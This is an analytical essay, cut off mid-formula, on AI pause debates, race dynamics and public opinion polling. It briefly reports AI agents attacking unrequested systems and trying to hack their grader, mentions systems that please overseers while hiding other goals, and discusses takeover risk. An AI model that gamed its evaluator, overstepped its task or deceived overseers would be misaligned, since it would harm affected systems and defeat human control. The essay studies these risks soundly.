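# Whether slowing AI hands the lead to less careful developers, and how worried the public is about AI

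## The two claims and the terms they use

Since early 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued in public about whether the companies that build artificial intelligence should slow down. People who favor slowing down think AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. Two of their opponents' many arguments come up often. The first is that careful developers would stop while less careful ones went on and took the lead. The second is that few people worry much about AI, so the danger must be small or can wait.

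A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause in April 2023 "because it will simply benefit China", but he also thought people might be understating the risks (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Someone else might think that no rival could catch up in time and still see no danger that justifies a pause.

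### What slowing down can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is far behind now. Developers train these models by running huge amounts of data through them and adjusting their internal numbers, called parameters, until their output improves. Training takes compute, which means chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. Most leading American developers don't publish the parameters of their best models. A model whose parameters are published is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

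A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a stated time or until developers meet a stated condition. The best-known proposal, from 2023, was for a pause of at least six months. Signatories of a 2025 statement instead wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described that statement as building on the earlier call for a pause.

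Pacing is a milder approach that slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, once told ChinaTalk that the China argument against slowing down was "absolutely correct", but he now advocates pacing. Under his definition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), companies keep training models but take enough time to safeguard them and to align them, which means getting them to act as their developers intend. Outside evaluators confirm that the companies have done both.

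Restraint is unilateral when one company or country slows down or pauses while its rivals continue. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, recommended this in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Restraint is coordinated when several rivals slow down or pause under shared terms that can be checked. A company has much less reason to keep its word if it cannot see whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

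Restraint can be coordinated at one level and unilateral at another. If every American developer stopped under a common agreement, the companies would be coordinating with each other, but the United States would be acting unilaterally with respect to China. Amodei's plan has a separate step for each level. First, Anthropic lets in outside evaluators on its own initiative. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Much of the disagreement about "a pause" arises because people often have different levels in mind.

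### The open letter of March 2023

The dispute reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the labs as caught in a race to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. The dangers it listed included propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

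They also wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. Meanwhile, they wanted lawmakers to set up regulators, track large pools of compute, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. Research in general and products already on the market could continue.

This was a call for coordinated restraint, as defined above. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter contains no procedure for verification. The institute partly addressed this nine days after the letter's date, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for how powerful the resulting model would be, so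 that a pause could cover every run above some threshold.

Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the first signatories, who numbered more than 1,100 according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute later counted 31,810 signatures. Pranksters added a few fake signatures early on, after the text leaked ahead of schedule, and the institute had to clean up its list. Some of the real signatories did not believe in a six-month pause. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a later debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that nobody could be found to argue for the simple six-month version, although many participants had signed the letter. They had signed to support various stronger or subtler positions, and the letter was a compromise between these.

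Critics responded to the call for a pause within a day. Their reasons varied widely, and Meyer (2023) grouped them in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. The linguist Emily Bender said the call was hype that helped companies sell their products. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a pause would not address harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation and leaks of personal data. Tim Hwang, who ran a data company, thought it impractical to tell a whole industry to stop making money. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, pointed out that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and thought they would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they did not understand.

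Another objection was that rivals would not pause. The investor Daniel Petre asked whether people really believed that the Chinese or the Russians would stop if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did. Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says* quotes the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman as saying that a pause "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up", and reports that he compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project while the Nazis worked on a bomb. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that may prove uncontrollable.

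No major developer paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not signed, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, said Google would not comply. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead", and Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting, and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, complained that companies acknowledged that a pause might be needed but would not say when or how one might happen.

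The episode therefore left Ackman's prediction untested. Nobody stopped, so nobody had the chance to catch up with a developer that had.

### The claim that a pause helps less careful developers

Ackman's sentence is short because it leaves most of the argument unspoken. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. A pause binds careful developers and not the rest.
2. The rest catch up before the pause ends.
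3. The rest are less careful.
4. Arriving first decides the outcome.
5. The safety gained in the meantime does not make up for this.

Premise 1 concerns who would comply with a pause. Astral Codex Ten gives the usual reason for believing it, which is that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to comply, so a badly enforced pause hurts only them. Nora Belrose, who took part in the debate the post describes, expected illegal labs to appear inside the pausing countries and the least cautious researchers to take jobs, perhaps remotely, with labs elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute disagreed in 2023, arguing that only a very small group of developers had the means to train such models at all, which, if true, means a pause would have to bind only a few parties.

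Premise 2 depends on whether a pause lasts longer than the follower needs to catch up. A developer's lead is how long ago it had the capability its follower has now. If a follower's model today is as good as the one the leader had eight months ago, the lead is eight months. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, and it can differ from the lead. It will be shorter if the leader's methods and results spread to the follower (diffusion) through published papers, staff who change jobs, or theft. It will be longer if the follower is short of compute. If catch-up time is eight months, the leader will still be ahead after a six-month pause but not after a twelve-month one.

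This is why some people who accept that rivals would continue still favor a pause. Astral Codex Ten observes that a developer with a two-year lead could spend nearly all of that time on safety work and still arrive first if it knew how big its lead was and when the dangerous stage was about to begin, but it might not know either.

A less careful developer is a company, state or group that would build the same capability with weaker safeguards. A follower is not necessarily less careful. People in the debate usually call less careful developers "rogue" or "bad" actors, and in using these words they tend to assume premise 3 without arguing for it. Schmidt's remark about China identifies who would benefit, but whether that benefit is dangerous depends on how Chinese developers test and guard their models. A less careful developer could also be an American company a few months behind a more cautious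 American rival.

People hold premise 4 in more than one form. Trump's version is "whoever wins AI, wins", which Leavy (2026) endorses in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy sees two ways to win: making the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, or reaching superintelligence first. Anthropic makes the more modest argument that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI, so democracies should lead. Second place in a race to superintelligence might be worth nothing, but influence over standards comes in degrees, and a country that loses it may win some of it back. Losing the lead therefore does less harm the more the competition is over standards rather than superintelligence.

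Premise 5 concerns how the gains from a pause compare with the losses, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. In this example, a careful developer who does not pause has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, safety work done during a pause would cut this to 6 percent, and a less careful developer who arrives first has a 20 percent chance. Whoever arrives first is also assumed to settle the matter. The pause then lowers the overall risk as long as the chance that it hands over the lead is below about 29 percent. If the safety work achieves nothing, a pause that carries any chance of losing the lead raises the overall risk. So even someone who grants that a pause could help a less careful rival has to ask how likely that is and how much the extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals on the second point, arguing that the models of the day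 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

### The claim that low concern means low risk

The argument from public opinion has two steps. The first is that few people are worried about AI. The second is that this shows that the danger is small, or at least that dealing with it should wait.

Pollsters measure worry about AI in two ways that are easy to confuse. Concern is what people report when asked whether AI worries them. Salience is how high they rank an issue among all the issues that matter to them. A bus driver surveyed before an election might say she is very worried about AI because she has read about systems that escape their tests and her son is training to be a translator. Asked to rank ten issues a few minutes later, she might put rent first, then her mother's medical bills, then crime, with AI ninth. Her answers are consistent, but one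 newspaper could truthfully report that she is very worried about AI and another that she hardly thinks about it when she votes.

Her two answers would also change for different reasons. If a war broke out the next week, she might drop AI to tenth place without worrying about it any less. She can be very worried about all ten issues at once, but she can rank only one of them first.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a survey with direct questions about AI, while Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, ranks political issues by how much they matter to voters. Someone who wants to show that the public is calm about AI, or alarmed by it, can often do so by choosing which kind of poll to use. They can also choose the framing, which is the words, comparisons and context used to present a question or argument. A question about slowing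 AI "to prevent accidents" may well get different answers from one about slowing it "while China continues".

The second step combines two arguments. The first is that the danger is small, which relies on the public to detect risk and works only if people would notice this risk and judge it roughly right. The second is that the matter should wait, which treats the public as entitled to set priorities, and for that purpose salience counts for more than concern. The bus driver's ranking of AI in ninth place might be a reason for a politician to deal with rents first, but it is no evidence that she thinks AI is safe. Supporters of a pause also appeal to public opinion. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who signed the 2023 letter, cited surveys six months later as confirmation that the public was very concerned. Such concern cannot show that AI is dangerous if a lack of concern cannot show that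 it is safe.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the two claims. Essays give reasons for and against all five premises, but few measurements. Mathematical models, which derive consequences from an assumed lead, catch-up time and level of risk, are most useful for premises 4 and 5. Laboratory games, in which volunteers play developers in a race, bear on premise 1 because they show whether people hold back when a rival may not. The gaps between real developers' models are evidence on premise 2, and those developers' safety practices are evidence on premise 3. Past cases in which scientists or companies held back are also evidence on premise 1, and on premise 5 where someone recorded what they did with the time. For the argument from public opinion, polls measure how many people are worried, and experiments on question wording show how reliable those numbers are. Surveys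 of AI researchers and studies of how people perceive risk bear on whether the public's level of worry tracks the danger.

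## Essays for and against the claim that a pause helps less careful developers

Bill Ackman stated his objection to a pause in one sentence. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, had published a longer version of the same objection in 2022. In 2023 Alexander nonetheless put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent.

Katja Grace, a cofounder of the research group AI Impacts, summarized Alexander's reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) so that she could answer them. His main worry was that a campaign for slower progress would mostly affect the people who listened to it, slowing the United States more than other countries and friendly companies more than reckless ones. Reckless developers would then build advanced AI first, and the world's survival would depend on their competence and its future on their values. He also thought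 that coordinating with the whole world to prevent this looked very hard, since some countries are large, frightening and difficult to talk to. His final reason was that a campaign against AI companies would put at risk safety researchers' friendships with people there who help get safety taken seriously.

Alexander accepted that a slowdown would constrain careful developers, that worse ones would catch up, and that being first would decide the outcome.

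Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had a related worry that badly designed legislation might stop only the developers who were already concerned and leave the work to those who were least concerned. He had no objection in principle to a global pause backed by regulation, and a rule that covered every developer would address his worry. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, gave an example of how a rule could miss some developers. If the law defined a frontier model by its number of parameters, a lab could build one with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently. Enforcement would also get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

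Grace replies that "slowing down AI" covers far more than a public campaign against the friendliest companies. It could mean less funding, moving researchers to less risky projects, or halting one category of work until someone can show that it is safe. Some of the measures she lists would slow followers more than leaders. If a lab publishes less of its useful research, the labs that copy it slow down, and restrictions on the chip trade slow down whoever cannot buy chips. Neither measure shrinks the leader's advantage. Alexander's point is a strong objection to public pressure on leading companies, but a weak one to secrecy or chip controls.

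Grace also objects that people in the field often treat small effects as zero. They dismiss a regulation that would miss one dangerous project, or a delay that could not last forever, as though it achieved nothing. She also thinks coordination is less unusual than it sounds. People around the world avoid eating sand without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Human cloning is a closer comparison, since scientists in many countries avoid it without any explicit agreement between governments, even though she thinks cloning could make those countries more competitive.

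The comparison with sand works only if developers believe that AI would be bad for them. Grace concedes that they may be firmly wrong about this, and most current AI company leaders say they can build the technology safely. Participants in the 2023 debate also disagreed about what the history of nuclear weapons implied. Gerald Monroe thought it showed that pauses were impossible, because many countries had built the bomb. David Manheim, who wanted a pause, pointed out that some arms treaties had worked and that fewer countries had the bomb than would have had it without them. By the end, Monroe had persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought, though not hopeless.

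### What happens when a pause ends

Belrose made two further arguments that would apply even without rival developers. One was that a pause would make later progress more abrupt. A ban on training large models stops developers from using better chips, but chipmakers can keep producing them. When the ban ends, every developer can train on hardware that improved in the meantime, and models get much better in one jump. People in the field call this backlog of unused hardware a compute overhang. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can meet each new problem in a fairly weak system first.

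The size of the jump depends a lot on the length of the pause. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers would get about 19 percent more per dollar after a six-month pause and nearly six times as much after five years. An overhang from hardware alone was therefore a weak objection to the six months that the Future of Life Institute asked for, but it is a serious objection to the longer pauses that many signatories of its letter preferred.

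Belrose doubted that a government would manage to spread out the jump by lifting a long ban in stages. She expected that as countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure would build to end it as soon as possible, making a gradual restart difficult. This part of her argument does depend on rivals, because their progress would create the pressure.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong writer wolajacy also opposes a pause but expects almost the opposite aftermath. wolajacy argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. A pause would scare investors off, possibly for a long time, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than the moderate risk of extinction that comes with trying.

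A single pause is very unlikely to produce both Belrose's sudden leap and wolajacy's long winter. Which is more likely depends on whether investors expect the pause to end. If investors everywhere stop funding AI, a reckless company that depends on them stalls too, but a state that pays for its own program does not.

Belrose also argued that a pause would weaken the feedback that safety researchers get. In her view, people learn how to make AI safe by working with advanced models, which they would not have during a pause. She thought researchers who had theorized about dangerous AI before any capable models existed had been wrong and had sent others down dead ends that still confused the field. One of her examples was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction alignment research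 later took.

During a halt to training, researchers could still study the models that already exist. They would lose what they would have learned from the next ones, and how much that matters depends on how much they can still learn from current ones. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, but describes current ones as an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If he is right, Belrose's argument about feedback was good when she made it but is much weaker now.

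She was also optimistic about alignment in general. She took developers' success in getting language models to behave, for example by refusing to produce racist remarks, as a sign that the work was going well. Others replied that a system might learn to please the people who had power over it while keeping different goals. Her optimism matters a great deal for her conclusion, because someone who expects alignment to go well anyway sees little to gain from extra time, so almost any chance of helping a less careful developer is enough to rule out a pause. After the debate, Manheim thought that most of the disagreement was, like this one, about what would happen rather than what people valued.

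### Delayed medicine and a pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried about pauses that nobody could end. Astral Codex Ten lists his examples, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, several bans on genetic engineering, and nuclear regulation so strict that power plant construction almost stopped for decades. He thought an indefinite pause on AI would either collapse and release a large overhang all at once, or require governments to maintain it with increasingly harsh international pressure.

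Enforcement would have to get stricter as training gets cheaper. At first, governments could enforce a pause by watching a few data centers full of specialized chips. But chips and training methods both improve, so each year smaller groups could train dangerous models. Alexander considers the point at which a laptop is enough, and governments have to either restrict ordinary computers or give up. He expects them to give up, since voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. In that case, a long pause would end with people getting around it, and the first to do so would likely be those who care least about the rules. Barnett was willing to consider a licensing system instead.

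Grace uses much the same history to reach a different conclusion. To show that restraint is possible, she lists technologies that people held back out of caution. One is vaccines against strep A, which the Food and Drug Administration banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. The ban shows that regulators can hold back something valuable for a long time, but it is also a good example of what Barnett fears.

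Four years later, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace called the risk of a very long halt low. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She compared people who worry about a very long halt to a person on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. She argued that people will not forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters think. She may be right that a halt would not last forever, but the strep A ban lasted about thirty years even though nobody forgot about vaccines.

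Barnett also counted the people who would die waiting for medicines that advanced AI could have found sooner. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. How much these deaths should weigh against a pause again depends on its length. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would have to cut that chance by 7.5 points. So for anyone who shares Alexander's estimate of the danger, delayed medicine is a fairly weak argument against a short pause, but a considerable one against the indefinite pause Barnett had in mind.

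### Spending the lead just before the danger

Alexander did not oppose every pause. In 2023, he described a "surgical pause", in which developers use a two-year lead for safety work and still finish first. They continue until they are about to build dangerous AI, then stop. Stopping late gives safety researchers the most advanced models to study, and restarting before competitors catch up keeps the lead. One leading lab could do this alone, without an agreement or a law. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar, with varying degrees of believability.

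A company can mistime its pause if it misjudges the size of its lead or when the danger will start. Suppose it believes it is 24 months ahead and plans a 20-month pause. If its real lead is 14 months, its rival passes it six months before it restarts. Supporters of the surgical pause suggest being very conservative about both unknowns, but this is hard. It means stopping early, in case the danger starts sooner than expected, and stopping briefly, in case the lead is smaller than expected. A company that does both may restart too soon and have less of a lead left by the time the danger does arrive.

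In the fall of 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in an essay against "SURA", his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He was criticizing people who want careful companies to stop, and their staff to resign, whatever anyone else does. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the best outcome is a global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A, and people should try for it. But a pause probably won't happen, and many of the futures in which humanity survives don't include one. In those futures, which he calls Plan C, it helps if the leading companies take alignment seriously. Persuading the companies that do to drop out ruins Plan C and improves the odds of Plan A only a little, if at all.

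Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, agrees, and argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a lead matters even if nobody wins outright, because safety is expensive. A company has to pay for monitoring and sometimes delay when a situation looks risky, which it can do only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and companies would adopt riskier strategies. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so a pause now would use up the lead too early. Mechanize, an AI company that Barnett helped to found, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent of the sponsorship.

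Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He breaks Plan C into four steps: the careful companies race to widen their lead, agree among themselves to pause close to the point of real danger, put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist argument that we are the good guys and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. Alexander once distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing in the second group, because a reckless developer who believes in its own good intentions can follow the same plan.

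Alexander answered that his first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. In the passage Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on a pause. This is a weakness in Plan C, because the companies would first compete as hard as they can and then have to trust each other when they are closest to winning.

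In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving complains that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause, and describes a better one. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped training more capable models and moves the people involved to alignment and products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If the others don't follow, it starts training again, so less careful developers gain only the time between the announcement and the restart.

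Irving also doubts that getting a company to promise to pause once others do is easier than getting it to pause. To keep such a promise, the company would have to judge its rivals' actions from ambiguous evidence, and companies rarely act on such evidence. But his own plan has the same problem, because the company has to decide at some point that nobody is following. The problem may be less severe there, because if the evidence is unclear, the company can restart on a date it chose in advance.

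Mowshowitz takes a position between Alexander and the people he criticizes. He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is unlikely, and he agrees that the fallback would suffer if every careful company stopped. But he doubts that the choice is so stark at the margin. He expects that reasonable efforts to get people to stop would, on balance, help even the fallback, though he isn't sure.

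### Whether there is anything to win

Nearly all of the arguments so far assume that winning the AI race is worth something. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that racing is not in the racer's own interest. They think a race makes catastrophe more likely, partly because it leaves too little time for safety research and partly because it could unsettle the balance between nuclear powers. They also question how much the winner would gain, since it might not completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could achieve most of what racers hope for at much lower risk. Someone who accepts these arguments can think a country is better off pausing even if it might lose its lead.

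Grace has long suspected that people are too quick to see an arms race. In an arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other side does. If an advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, a country gains nothing by building it first. Its best move is to hold back and convince its rival that the danger is real. But two countries that wrongly believe they are in an arms race will behave as if they were in one.

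Bauschard makes a similar point about the United States and China in *The Race to What?* (2026), where he asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. Drones, the usual military example, need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as AI. So a lead on a benchmark matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent. If so, a large American lead could cause the conflict its supporters want it to prevent.

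The most radical objection is that nobody can control a superhuman system, so it hardly matters who builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bauschard does not go as far, but he asks why a technology powerful enough to override every other source of national strength should stay under the control of the United States.

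This objection changes the calculation even if it is only partly true. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a pause was worth it as long as the chance of losing the lead was below about 29 percent. Suppose instead that the risk of disaster is 90 percent if the careful developer leads without pausing, 80 percent if it leads after a pause, and 95 percent if the less careful developer leads. The pause is then worth it up to about a 67 percent chance of losing the lead. The closer all developers are to certain disaster, the less difference it makes if a less careful one takes the lead. If careful developers can make the risk small, as most of their leaders believe, it matters a lot which developer leads.

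### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Dario Amodei, one of those leaders, set out a position in 2026 that depends on both the size of the American lead and the value of extra time. His September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could soon outpace anyone's ability to understand them. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

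Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks developers in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects may pull ahead, and he expects them to run the alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if they avoid those risks, he thinks they could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to dominate democracies. Amodei therefore accepts that Chinese developers would carry on and catch up, that they would be less careful, and that it matters who leads. But he rejects the idea that the time gained would be worth little. His reasoning is similar to that for a surgical pause, except that developers would use up their lead gradually.

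Bauschard finds a contradiction in this. Amodei warns that AI built by American companies could escape human control, but he imagines Chinese AI as a weapon that reliably obeys the state. Amodei's mention of China's alignment risks is a partial answer, since a Chinese system that nobody could control would also endanger Americans. But if Chinese leaders also saw that danger, they would have their own reason to slow down.

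The limit is not completely fixed. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models and thinks democracies have a substantial lead in it. Restricting China's access to chips would lengthen the lead. If a follower eight months behind can work only half as fast as the leader did, it needs sixteen months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

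In November he went into more detail about American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and legislation to pace the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

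Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei says a company can improve safety across the industry by setting an example, and can do so most effectively when it is in the lead. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. Amodei may still be right about the risks, but he is judging a question on which his company's existence depends.

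In December, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low", but thought the United States should try. In June, the company had said that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries to stop at once under rules that everyone could check, as CNA reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that Amodei sees a more likely outcome in which democracies hold China back by tightening security and export controls, while China limits its own development because AI also threatens the Communist Party.

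The December statement fits the November essay fairly well if "undesirable" referred mainly to a pause without China and "infeasible" to one with China. Some tension remains, because a global pause would address the fear that an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first, but it would delay the benefits as much as a unilateral pause. Amodei seems willing to accept that delay, since he thinks a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two.

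### Pausing before there is a deal

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would take these steps in a different order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains the group's view that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. They should then go as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

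The group's fallback shows that it also sees a danger in falling behind. It differs from Amodei mostly about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so slowing down by the length of the lead would not be enough. Amodei writes as though a year or two might be enough, and his November essay says little about international coordination. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

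Pausing first uses up the American lead during the talks. If the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for six months of talks that fail, while Chinese developers keep working at full speed, it has about two months left for safety work. Amodei's sequence keeps those six months, but it gives China less reason to believe that the United States would really stop. Neither he nor Lifland has strong evidence about how Chinese leaders would respond to an American pause. If they would ignore it, as Amodei's low odds for a global freeze suggest, pausing first would use up most of the lead on failed talks. But if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, the months that Amodei's sequence saves would not be enough either.

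## Mathematical models of a leader that slows while a rival continues

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long the American lead would last during a pause and how much safer each extra month would make AI. Nobody has measured either quantity. A mathematical model can show what follows from a guess and which guesses affect the result most, but it can't supply the numbers.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

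Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

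Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

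If two teams are bitter enemies (enmity e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so risks less by cutting corners. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because talent then matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

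Less obviously, information increases the risk. If the two enemies learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, and so does the rival. A team that knows nothing would take the same risk for a much smaller chance of changing the outcome. Extra teams can lower the risk, an exception to the rule about them, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

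Armstrong and colleagues assume premise 4, that arriving first decides the outcome, but not premise 3, that followers are less careful. All the teams in their model have the same values and become careless because of competition. When teams know their own capabilities, though, the weaker ones choose less safety, so a follower may well be less careful simply because it is behind.

Neither team pauses in this model, but its equations also show what one team's caution would do. Suppose that one of two enemy teams commits to complete safety and the other believes it. The other team's best choice is then s ≈ 0.82 instead of 0.5, because it no longer has to cut so many corners to win. It wins more often, two times out of three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent. Even if it didn't change its behavior, the chance would fall to 44 percent. But once the other team becomes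 more careful, the first would gain by cutting its own safety again, so the other team needs a reason to believe the commitment.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

That model does not include time, so it does not address premise 2, that the rest catch up before the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds time. In its model, a follower trails the leader by a capability gap G. The follower's own research moves it forward at speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, so its total speed is a + δG.

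When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed. Both the gap and the help from diffusion get smaller as the follower approaches, so after t months the remaining gap is

(G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

where G is the gap at the moment the leader stopped and e is now the usual mathematical constant. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δG/a

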